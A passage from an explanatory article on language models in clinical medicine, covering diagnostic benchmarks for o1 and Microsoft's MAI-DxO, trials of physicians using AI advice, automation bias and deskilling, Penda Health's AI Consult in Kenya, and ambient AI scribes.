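| Admission to the ward or intensive care | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

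The model led the better physician by nine patients at triage but only two at admission, when its advantage was no longer statistically significant. The lead may have shrunk partly because the admission notes included the hospital doctors' own assessment and plan, which would normally name the disease they suspected. A reader could then score well largely by agreeing with them. The triage notes gave only the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, with a short note and a presumptive diagnosis recorded by the nurse. The triage result is therefore better evidence that the model can work out a diagnosis for itself.

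The two internists whom o1 beat had never met the patients and worked only from the notes. The researchers did not score the doctors who treated the patients, so the result does not show that o1 beat them too. Two internists are also a small sample of physicians. Every patient had been ill enough to admit, so the test did not show whether the model would recognise somebody who could safely go home. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the paper did not analyse where the model failed, so its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients or people who do not speak English.

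At triage, the model's list of possible diagnoses omitted the right answer for 25 of the 76 patients. These misses are less alarming because nobody has to settle on a diagnosis at that point. The nurse's job is to decide how soon a physician should see the patient. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often concern urgency, immediate treatment and where to send the patient more than the diagnosis. A model could correctly diagnose meningitis and still fail to mark the patient as urgent.

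### Published puzzles and the older programs

The team's other experiments used o1-preview, the version OpenAI released before o1. One tested the model on all 143 diagnostic conferences from 2021 to September 2024 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the series that had supplied INTERNIST-I's test cases. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of them and ranked it first in 52%. INTERNIST-I's builders had to drop cases involving diseases the program lacked, which was not necessary with o1-preview.

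However, o1-preview's training data may have included the published answers. That data ended in October 2023, and the model did slightly worse on conferences published after that date (73.5% correct) than on earlier ones (79.8%). The difference could easily be due to chance. But judging from these percentages, only 34 of the conferences were new to the model, too few to rule out a modest benefit from memory.

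The conferences also allow a rough comparison with DXplain and the other diagnostic programs of the 1990s. When Brodeur and colleagues compared published results, the language models did better, but the programs had been tested on different sets of conferences. DXplain scored 68% in the pooled tests described earlier, but those also used different cases, and such tests often allowed much longer lists than the seven or eight diagnoses in o1-preview's sample answers. The language model's lead may therefore be larger than the ten-point gap between 68% and 78%.

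Another comparison uses cases from the 1994 study that tested DXplain against three rival programs. These cases have never been made public, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them. On six of them, o1-preview had a median score of 97%, compared with 52% to 71% for the old programs on the full set. But the newer scoring also gave points for citing evidence for and against each diagnosis and for proposing sensible next steps, which were not part of the old programs' task. Researchers need to run a language model and DXplain on the same cases, and score them in the same way, to find out whether the language model is better and by how much.

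On 20 teaching cases, o1-preview earned a perfect score for 78 of its 80 written explanations of its reasoning, while senior physicians did so for 28 of 80. For a patient who might have meningitis, it matters more whether the first list of possible causes includes the diseases that a physician must not miss. The model's lists included a median of 92% of these diseases, which was not significantly better than the result for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, or for senior or junior physicians.

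### Choosing a treatment

Brodeur's team tested decisions about the next steps after a diagnosis, using questions on five written cases based on real patients. In an earlier study, 25 physician experts had helped develop the cases and agree on a scoring guide, and GPT-4 and practising physicians had answered the same questions. The table shows the median scores alongside those for the six diagnostic cases from 1994.

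| | Diagnostic cases | Treatment cases |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 42% |
| Physicians using their ordinary reference sources | 74% | 34% |

GPT-4 already scored close to the maximum on diagnosis but earned fewer than half the points on treatment. At least in that model, skill at diagnosis evidently did not bring skill at treatment. The later model improved mostly in treatment, where it led the physicians by 48 points in the statistical analysis. Its 20-point lead in diagnosis fell just short of statistical significance because there were only six cases.

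The physicians' 34% is the share of available points that their written answers earned, so it does not mean that they would mistreat two out of three patients. A physician who routinely checks kidney function may not write it down, while a language model tends to write down everything, and this may have inflated the gap. The blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, also argues that the difference cannot be cleanly attributed to the model being better than physicians. But GPT-4 can also write at length, and it scored 42%, so length alone probably does not explain a score of 89%.

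The model also did well at choosing tests. For 136 of the journal's conferences, two physicians compared its plan with what the hospital had done. They judged it had picked the right test in 87.5% of cases and a helpful one in another 11%. It made these choices after reading the whole case presentation, when most of the investigation was over.

### A simulated panel that orders its own tests

A physician has to decide which facts to look for, and a finished case presentation leaves out that work. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tried to restore it by turning 304 of the journal's conferences into exercises that begin with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or program can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

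A separate language model, called the Gatekeeper, holds the full case and releases a finding only in reply to a specific request, so asking for "blood work" gets nothing. In early trials, players often asked for tests that the published article did not mention, and they could tell from the reply "not available" that they were on the wrong track. The researchers therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a plausible result consistent with the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another model judged the final answers against a scoring guide written by physicians, counting an answer as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis.

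Every test had a price, taken from an American health system's list, and each round of questions and examination cost $300. Without prices, a program could do well by ordering every scan available.

Microsoft's own system for these exercises is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. It has one language model play five doctors with different duties. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart, a job INTERNIST-I did by counting points. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders a test or gives its diagnosis.

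In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and reached the wrong diagnosis. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked whether he had drunk hand sanitiser. He had, and a blood test confirmed it. The total cost was $795.

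The main results in the 2025 paper were as follows.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without reference sources | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with cost control | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Without the panel, o3 was nearly as accurate but spent more than three times as much. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, perhaps because it stopped them from settling on an answer too soon.

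The physicians' score of about 20% came from 21 participants, mostly primary care doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on the 56 most recent cases and spent an average of just under 12 minutes on each. The researchers barred them from using search engines, medical websites or language models because the journal's cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. This precaution was reasonable, but it also took away the tools a physician would turn to first with a baffling patient.

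In October 2026, *Science* published a newer version of the work that added a second group of physicians, who could use references. According to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the 304 cases, physicians without references in 22%, and those with textbooks and the internet in 36%. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) therefore described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, down from four times as accurate in the 2025 paper. Access to references apparently accounted for a good part of the original gap, though much of it remained.

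DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese column, retells the case of a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and loose teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5 alone pursued a nerve disorder and finally attributed the symptoms to a combination of causes. The panel linked the bleeding gums to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

The researchers also ran the system on records of patients admitted through an American emergency department. It diagnosed 80% of these cases correctly, compared with 47% for physicians. These cases resemble ordinary hospital work more than the journal's puzzles do. The 80% is not comparable with o1's 67% at triage because the two studies gave their models different amounts of information.

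### What carries over to patients

The physicians in these studies read the same material as the models and did worse. Arguably, the missing examination handicapped both, and the notes were equally untidy for both. Some medical work closely resembles the tests. A specialist who advises a colleague by telephone, or sorts referral letters by urgency, has only someone else's account of the patient. The results suggest that a good language model could already do much of that work at least as well as a typical generalist. OpenAI had replaced o1-preview with stronger models before the *Science* paper appeared, and Brodeur and colleagues expected the newer ones to do as well or better.

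However, the restriction to text handicapped only the physicians, who could not look at the patient, listen to the breathing or notice that something was wrong. A language model that reads text could not have done these things anyway. The physicians' scores are therefore a poor guide to how they would do at the bedside, which the studies did not measure.

Microsoft's exercises leave the same gap, although the machine does more in them. The panel has to think to ask whether the schoolteacher's rash fades under pressure, but the Gatekeeper then replies in clinical language, as if a competent examiner had just pressed a glass against her skin. Google's AMIE at least had to get its facts from actors speaking as patients.

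The choice of cases also matters, because the journal publishes those that are difficult and instructive. Nori and colleagues point out that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often the system would find a serious disease in somebody who did not have one. Most people with a headache need neither a scan nor a specialist. The exercises cannot show whether a system tuned on rare diseases would investigate many of them, at around $2,400 each, or stop after a few sensible questions.

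The physicians' low scores also partly reflect this choice of cases. A primary care doctor who sees a possible rare cancer is supposed to recognise that something is wrong and refer the patient, not name the tumour. 박 notes, citing the technology site TechCrunch, that specialists or teams handle cases this hard in practice. Nori and colleagues ask whether the machine should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital. If the comparison is with a hospital, the machine's score should be measured against 100%, because the hospital's doctors eventually found the answer in every published case.

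A 2026 study by Rao and colleagues offers some contrary evidence about how the models reason. The hospital group Mass General Brigham announced it under the heading *ai chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*. According to the company blog M3 Global Research, the study found that models commit to a diagnosis too early and are not ready to work alone. Microsoft's team saw the same tendency in o3 and built one member of the panel to counter it, so better design may reduce the problem.

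Neither study could test how a program handles a patient who needs treatment before the diagnosis is known, as the schoolteacher needs an antibiotic. Microsoft's exercises allow a program only to ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis. They count the dollar cost of each test but not the time it takes, so a program isn't penalized for waiting two days for a laboratory culture while the patient goes untreated. Nori and colleagues list such delays, along with the discomfort and risk of tests, among the factors a practical system would have to weigh. Microsoft has arranged with Beth Israel Deaconess to study MAI-DxO with real patients in the emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital, where a late antibiotic would count against the program.

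## What happens when a physician uses the machine's advice

When a hospital buys a language model, a physician normally receives its answers and can accept or ignore them. This arrangement seems safe and accurate because the physician and the model can catch each other's mistakes. In trials, physicians with a good model have usually done better than physicians without one, but often no better than the model alone.

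### The arithmetic of taking advice

Suppose a physician and a program separately diagnose the same 100 cases. The physician is right in 70 and the program in 80, but not always in the same ones. The physician then sees the program's answers and can change any diagnosis. The physician accepts the program's answer in half the cases where only the program was right, and in a fifth of the cases where only the physician was right.

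| Who was right at first | Cases | Right after the physician sees the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the program | 20 | 10 |
| Only the physician | 10 | 8 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 |

With the program's advice, the physician diagnoses eight more cases correctly than without it, but two fewer than the program does alone. A physician who always knew whether to trust the program or their own judgment would diagnose 90 correctly.

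If *a* is the share of right advice the physician accepts in the 20 cases, and *w* is the share of wrong advice accepted in the 10, the final score is

70 + 20*a* - 10*w*

A physician can easily improve with an adviser this good. Even tossing a coin at every disagreement would raise the physician's score from 70 to 75. Beating the program's score of 80 is much harder, because a physician who accepts right and wrong advice equally often will always land between 70 and 80. To beat it, the physician must accept right advice sufficiently more often than wrong advice. For example, a physician who accepts a fifth of the wrong advice must accept more than 60% of the right advice.

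A weaker program leaves the physician less room for error in deciding when to follow its advice. If the physician were right in 80 cases and the program in 70, with the physician alone right in 20 and the program alone right in 10, the same habits would raise the physician's score only from 80 to 81. Settling disagreements by coin toss would lower it to 75.

### Trials with written cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 trial comparing physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The scores measure points on a scoring guide rather than the share of diagnoses that were correct, so the arithmetic above applies only loosely. But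 the physicians evidently missed most of what the model could have given them, either because they rejected good advice or because they never obtained it from the model.

One proposed explanation was that the physicians did not know how to question the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by instructing GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the physician, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy physicians worked on the cases from the 2024 trial. Those who saw the model's analysis before answering scored 85%, and those who answered first and then saw it scored 82%. Physicians with ordinary reference sources scored 75%. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group using it.

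The 75% was the second group's score before they saw the model's analysis, so part of their improvement may have come from looking at the case twice. That does not explain the first group's 85%, because those physicians answered only once. Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the better results, since GPT-4 alone had scored about the same in 2024. Physicians may also have become more used to such tools, and about two thirds of those in the newer trial used generative AI more than once a month.

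The design did not keep the two opinions entirely separate. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses also appeared in the model's list in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, but in only 3% when the model had. GPT-4 seems to have used the physician's answer despite instructions to work independently. A physician who suspects influenza in the schoolteacher with the stiff neck might then see "influenza" on the model's list and take it as confirmation.

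Goh's team also ran a trial of treatment and testing decisions with 92 physicians, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). According to a short review of such trials by Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

The ALLIANCE trial, posted in August 2026, had almost the opposite result. Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and his colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in Europe, with 82 physicians at seven institutions in Germany and Norway. The physicians diagnosed three published cases of uncommon inflammatory diseases, using either the model or their ordinary methods. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), their leading diagnosis was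 right in 33.3% of cases with the model and 35.0% without it, but those using the model took an average of 94 seconds per case instead of 206. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) adds that both groups were right in about 23% of cases before consulting anything.

Prof. Valmed alone was also right in 33.3% of cases. A tool no better than a search engine could not be expected to make physicians much more accurate, however they used it. Saving nearly two minutes per case could still be useful in a busy clinic. However, the physicians may have saved some of that time by checking less, and Knitza's team thought many had relied on the model too much. With only three cases, one unusually hard disease could also have changed the result considerably.

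*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit. The model, RaDaR, is trained on rare diseases and small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. In the trial, 76 physicians from neurology, internal medicine and paediatrics each tried to diagnose five rare-disease cases from their own field. Unaided, physicians in both the control group and the RaDaR group were right about one time in eight. With an internet search, the control group diagnosed 28.0% of cases correctly. The group that had both RaDaR and the internet diagnosed 49.4% correctly, in about the same time per case.

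RaDaR also made the physicians more confident when they were wrong. They reported high confidence in 65.9% of wrong diagnoses with RaDaR and 27.1% without it. That works out to 60 confident errors in the RaDaR group's 180 cases and 39 in the control group's 200. RaDaR therefore reduced errors overall but raised the rate of confident ones from about 20 to 33 per 100 cases. Confident errors matter because a physician who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis may start treatment instead of ordering another test or calling a specialist.

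People working with a model have occasionally done better than either people or the model alone. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, reported a trial in which medical students using a language model outperformed both students without one and the model alone. They also took longer, 505 seconds per case compared with 287, and may have used the extra time to check the model's suggestions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled the available trials and found that clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone. The three trials that measured time showed no overall time saving.

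### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice when the evidence or one's own judgement should have led to a different answer. Agreeing with a machine that is usually right is sensible, so researchers can detect this bias only in cases where the machine was wrong.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 physicians who treat skin diseases. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the response of CORA, a language model that looks up guidelines and textbooks and cites passages from them. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's response and could then change their own answer. CORA's wrong responses were its own mistakes, and the researchers did not warn the physicians that some would be wrong.

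The published counts imply the following breakdown of the 736 answers.

| Who was right at first | Answers | Right after the physician saw CORA's response |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

With CORA's advice, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. It would have reached 87.5% if they had simply copied CORA, and 94% if they had always known whether to trust CORA or themselves. They accepted CORA's advice in 64% of the cases where only CORA was right and in 35% of the cases where only they were right. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to be more accurate than CORA. In six cases, physicians abandoned a right answer that CORA had also given, perhaps by accident.

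The citations affected physicians' decisions both when CORA was right and when it was wrong. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians who thought at least one passage supported CORA accepted its answer 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. Physicians often failed to notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but didn't establish the answer.

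These last figures come from only 48 answers. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who were already changing their minds may have judged the passages more generously. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to vary the citations deliberately to establish cause. But the result is worrying because developers often present citations as the way physicians can check a language model. The participants had to read and rate every passage, which a busy physician would probably not do.

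Other kinds of explanation have not solved the problem of physicians following bad advice either. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Jabbour's team in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. In another study, explanations that contained errors still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

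Physicians can also give a machine's advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of the probability of disease. The estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, though information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave too much weight to their own reading relative to the AI's. They also treated the two readings as independent evidence, although both came from the same image.

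When a radiologist and a program both flag the same faint shadow, the program's agreement is weaker evidence than a report that the patient has been coughing blood, because whatever misled one could have misled the other. A physician who treats the two readings as independent makes a mistake similar to that of INTERNIST-I, which counted bilirubin twice.

EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a study of four commercial image readers. They saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds per X-ray but did not make them more accurate, and false positives increased.

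### Real visits in Kenya

Unlike in an experiment, a wrong diagnosis during an ordinary visit can harm a patient, and other patients may be waiting. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model during such visits. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then work for a year under supervision. They do much of the work a family doctor would do in a richer country.

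Penda's first version of the tool, AI Consult, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The next version ran in the background, though clinicians still made every decision. Each time the clinician finished a part of the record, such as the history or the diagnosis, GPT-4o reviewed the notes and displayed a coloured signal. Green meant no concern, and yellow offered advice that the clinician could open or ignore. Red opened a message that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

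Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without this version of AI Consult across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians read a sample of the notes and marked errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply about 29 diagnostic errors per 100 visits with the tool and 35 without it, and about 48 treatment errors with it and 55 without.

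Some of this improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. A clinician who asked about a child's vaccinations but did not write down the answer would look careless to a reviewer, and a tool that prompts clinicians to complete the record would remove that apparent error. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could have been due to chance.

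Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed this with a randomised trial in 16 of Penda's clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

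The two groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. This is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. At most, the tool might have prevented about 13 failures per 1,000 patients. Because most patients in primary care recover anyway, even a useful tool can prevent few failures. The researchers estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

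For the trial, experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered their response justified in only 28%. Unlike the dermatologists who abandoned right answers, these officers erred mainly by not using good advice. Some may have had unrecorded reasons, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

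Even so, experts more often rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as appropriate. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost about four US cents per patient.

The advice can improve an individual visit even when it hardly changes the average. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an infant seen by a clinical officer named Njeri, who credits AI Consult with leading her to examine him more carefully. She used her stethoscope and heard a whoosh that suggested a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Njeri said that on any other day she would have missed it.

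### Deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of a skill from letting a machine do the work. A physician who always reads the model's list of possible diagnoses first may get worse at making one without it. That would be dangerous when the system fails, and it would also make the physician worse at recognizing the model's mistakes.

The first Penda study found some evidence of the opposite. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits that initially triggered a red signal fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians had learned to avoid the errors that triggered the signal. They may also have learned to write notes that didn't trigger it. To distinguish learning from the tool from learning to write for it, researchers would need to switch it off and see how the same clinicians performed.

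Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills, citing a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The study covered four centres that introduced software for spotting growths during camera examinations of the bowel but still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the software arrived, physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the software.

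A drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and the physicians were experienced. But the study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the software, so something else may have changed. The two periods involved different patients, some of whom may have had fewer adenomas. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations compared with 795, which could have made physicians hurry.

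Three months is a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of examinations. The physicians in the Polish study may instead have become less attentive because they were used to a program marking suspicious areas on the screen. If so, the effect might disappear after a few weeks without the program. Trainees who use the software from their first day might never acquire the skill, but the study did not test them. Its results are a good reason to measure physicians' unaided performance regularly, but they are weak evidence of how much skill physicians in general will lose.

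### Reviewing every case or dividing the cases

American doctors' organisations generally want AI to assist physicians and leave the decision to them. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", and the American College of Physicians says that AI should not displace a physician's judgement. In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that physicians' supervision may sometimes make AI less accurate. They thought AI alone would probably soon outperform both physicians working alone and physicians working with AI under their control at five tasks, including taking a history and forming a differential diagnosis.

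epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises their evidence. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in many fields besides medicine, found that people and AI did better together when the people were better than the AI to begin with. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse. Perhaps somebody who is good at a task can also recognise bad advice about it. Other research found that people often distrust advice from algorithms, especially if they are experts.

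Emanuel's group made an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, although it matched pairs of radiologists in one breast-screening study. Two of the group's four members have commercial interests in autonomous medical care, which is a reason to look closely at the source of their evidence, though it does not refute their argument. Nearly all of the evidence comes from written or simulated cases.

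Vignettes leave out one of the main reasons for having a physician review the advice, which is that the physician may know something the model does not. In a vignette both have the same facts, so when they disagree, the better reasoner is usually right. But a physician who knows that the schoolteacher's reaction to penicillin was only a mild rash should reject a warning against ceftriaxone, even from a model that usually chooses antibiotics better. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment also benefited from knowing the patient's history. Trials on vignettes therefore probably underestimate the value of review by a physician who has met the patient, though they are a better guide to review by one who has only read the same record as the model.

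The physician and the program can instead divide the cases. In the invented example at the start, suppose the program reports high confidence in 60 of the 100 cases. It is right in 57 of these, and the physician would be right in 45. In the other 40, the program would be right in 23 and the physician in 25. If the program alone decides the first group and the physician alone decides the second, they get 57 + 25 = 82 right, compared with 78 when the physician reviewed every case. The physician also has 40 cases to decide instead of 100 to review.

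Physician review would lower accuracy in the first group. Suppose the program is right and the physician wrong in 13 of the 60 cases, and the reverse is true in 1. A physician with the same habits as before would accept about half of the program's 13 corrections and finish with roughly 51 cases right, six fewer than the program would get without review.

Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their radiology data. Unless radiologists could learn to combine the AI's prediction with their own evidence properly, it was best to give most cases either to the radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist assisted by the AI. Breast-screening programmes are already trying a version of this, in which software clears the low-risk mammograms and radiologists read the rest.

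Dividing cases works only if the program's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. In the example, nobody looks at the three confident mistakes, and there could soon be many more if the program became overconfident after a change in equipment or patients. A hospital also has to consider which errors each group contains, because three missed cancers would matter more than three missed colds. Mammograms are relatively easy to divide because physicians look for the same disease in each one. A patient with a headache is harder to assign to a group, because deciding that the headache is routine is itself much of the diagnosis.

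Physicians who saw only difficult cases would also get little practice with ordinary ones, and trainees learn to recognise disease partly by seeing many patients who do not have it. A hospital could give physicians a random sample of the routine cases and compare their answers with the program's. This would preserve some practice and might reveal a rise in the program's errors.

Hospitals could also hide the program's answer until the physician has recorded a diagnosis, and send disagreements to a second physician. In the example, the second physician would review all 30 cases in which only one of the two was right, and the 60 in which both were right would need no further work. The second physician could not help in cases where the physician and the program had made the same mistake. To add much to the first two diagnoses, the second physician would need to examine the patient, or at least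 ask new questions.

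## Notes, messages and physicians' time

Physicians spend much of the day writing notes, entering orders and answering messages. Little of this work is diagnosis, but the next physician and every program that reads the record depend on what it contains. American hospitals moved most of this work onto computers in the 2010s, and they are now buying language models to reduce it.

### Hours at the computer

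For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky, Colligan and colleagues, 2016), observers followed 57 American physicians in four specialties for 430 office hours. According to Briones's summary in *The Hospitalist*, the physicians spent 49.2% of their time on the electronic record and other desk work, and 27% face to face with patients. In the examination room, they spent 37% of their time on the record and desk work. The 21 physicians who kept diaries reported another one to two hours of record work after hours.

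The researchers did not formally compare record systems, and physicians already had plenty of desk work when records were on paper. The figures therefore show how much time the work took, but not how much of that time computers had added.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) draws on record software logs for 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems between 2023 and 2025. The clinicians who later received AI scribes had been spending 7.4 hours in the record for every 8 hours of scheduled appointments. Notes and other documentation took 2.7 of those hours. About 3.5 hours fell outside scheduled hours or on days without appointments.

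These figures are scaled to eight hours of scheduled appointments, so a physician who has four hours of appointments and spends 3.7 hours in the record counts as spending 7.4 hours. Many physicians at university hospitals see patients for only part of the week, so some of the 3.5 hours probably falls on weekdays without a clinic rather than late at night. Subtracting the 3.5 hours leaves about 3.8 hours of record work within the eight scheduled hours, or 48%. That is very close to the 2016 share, although the two studies measured time differently. Record work also varies by specialty. NEJM Clinician puts it at about an hour per hour of care for primary care clinicians and 45 minutes for surgical specialists.

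### Who uses the data

Alerts and reminders work only if somebody has entered the facts they depend on. A drug warning also reaches the physician in time only if the physician enters the order into the computer. When orders were written on paper, a clerk or pharmacist could copy them out. MYCIN's builders had expected physicians to refuse to type answers for a computer, but electronic records required physicians to type whether or not they wanted the advice.

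Much of the data serves people outside the consultation. In the United States, the note largely determines the bill. *Administrative AI* (2026), a Peterson Health Technology Institute report on a workshop of hospital, insurance and technology leaders, describes how providers turn the account of a visit into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. Insurers pay according to the codes, which gives providers an incentive to document as much as they can.

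Insurers also use the record to decide whether to approve some tests and treatments in advance. Four large insurers together require approval for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of those codes. A physician who orders a scan may therefore need to record different facts depending on the patient's insurer. Regulators and hospital managers also want data to measure, for example, how quickly patients with sepsis receive antibiotics. Such measurement may well improve care eventually, but it gives the physician entering the data little immediate help. Physicians using ONCOCIN had entered their data more willingly because the program printed the note they needed.

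### Ambient scribes

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The physician asks the patient's permission and starts a recording, usually on a phone. The software transcribes the conversation, and a language model selects the medically relevant parts and arranges them under the usual headings. The physician then corrects the draft and signs it. The physician doesn't have to type during the visit, and the patient can describe the problem in any order.

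*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation study in primary care, found that documentation took 36.3% of the visit without an AI scribe and 11.2% with one. Time savings in real clinics have been much smaller. The table compares Rotenstein's study with two randomised trials, Lukac and colleagues' *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) and Afshar and Baumann's *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

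| Study | Clinicians | Change in time spent on notes | Change in exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein, not randomised | 1,809 with a scribe, 6,772 without | 16 minutes less per 8 scheduled hours | Not measured |
| Lukac, randomised | 238 physicians given DAX Copilot, Nabla or no scribe | Nabla: 9.5% less. DAX Copilot: 1.7% less, not significant | 0.23 to 0.32 points lower on a scale of 0 to 4 |
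| Afshar and Baumann, randomised | 66 clinicians who started in three waves | About 20 minutes less per 8-hour day | Share with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4% |

The savings were modest partly because physicians often did not use the scribe. In the Lukac trial, they used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If the whole 9.5% saving came from those visits, their notes took about a third less time. In Rotenstein's study, clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes, but only 32% of those with access were known to use it that much. The others might not save 27 minutes by using it more, because people who find a tool helpful are more likely to keep using it.

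Estimates also vary widely. PHTI estimates a saving of about two hours per physician per year. A saving of 16 minutes a day would total 36 hours a year for a physician who holds clinics three days a week for 45 weeks. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled the available studies and found that scribes reduced documentation time on average, but the plausible range included an increase.

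In Rotenstein's study, documentation time rose by about seven minutes per eight scheduled hours among clinicians without scribes and fell by about the same amount among those with them, so roughly half of the benefit came from avoiding an increase. At four of the five health systems, clinicians chose whether to use a scribe, and those who used one may have differed from the rest in other ways.

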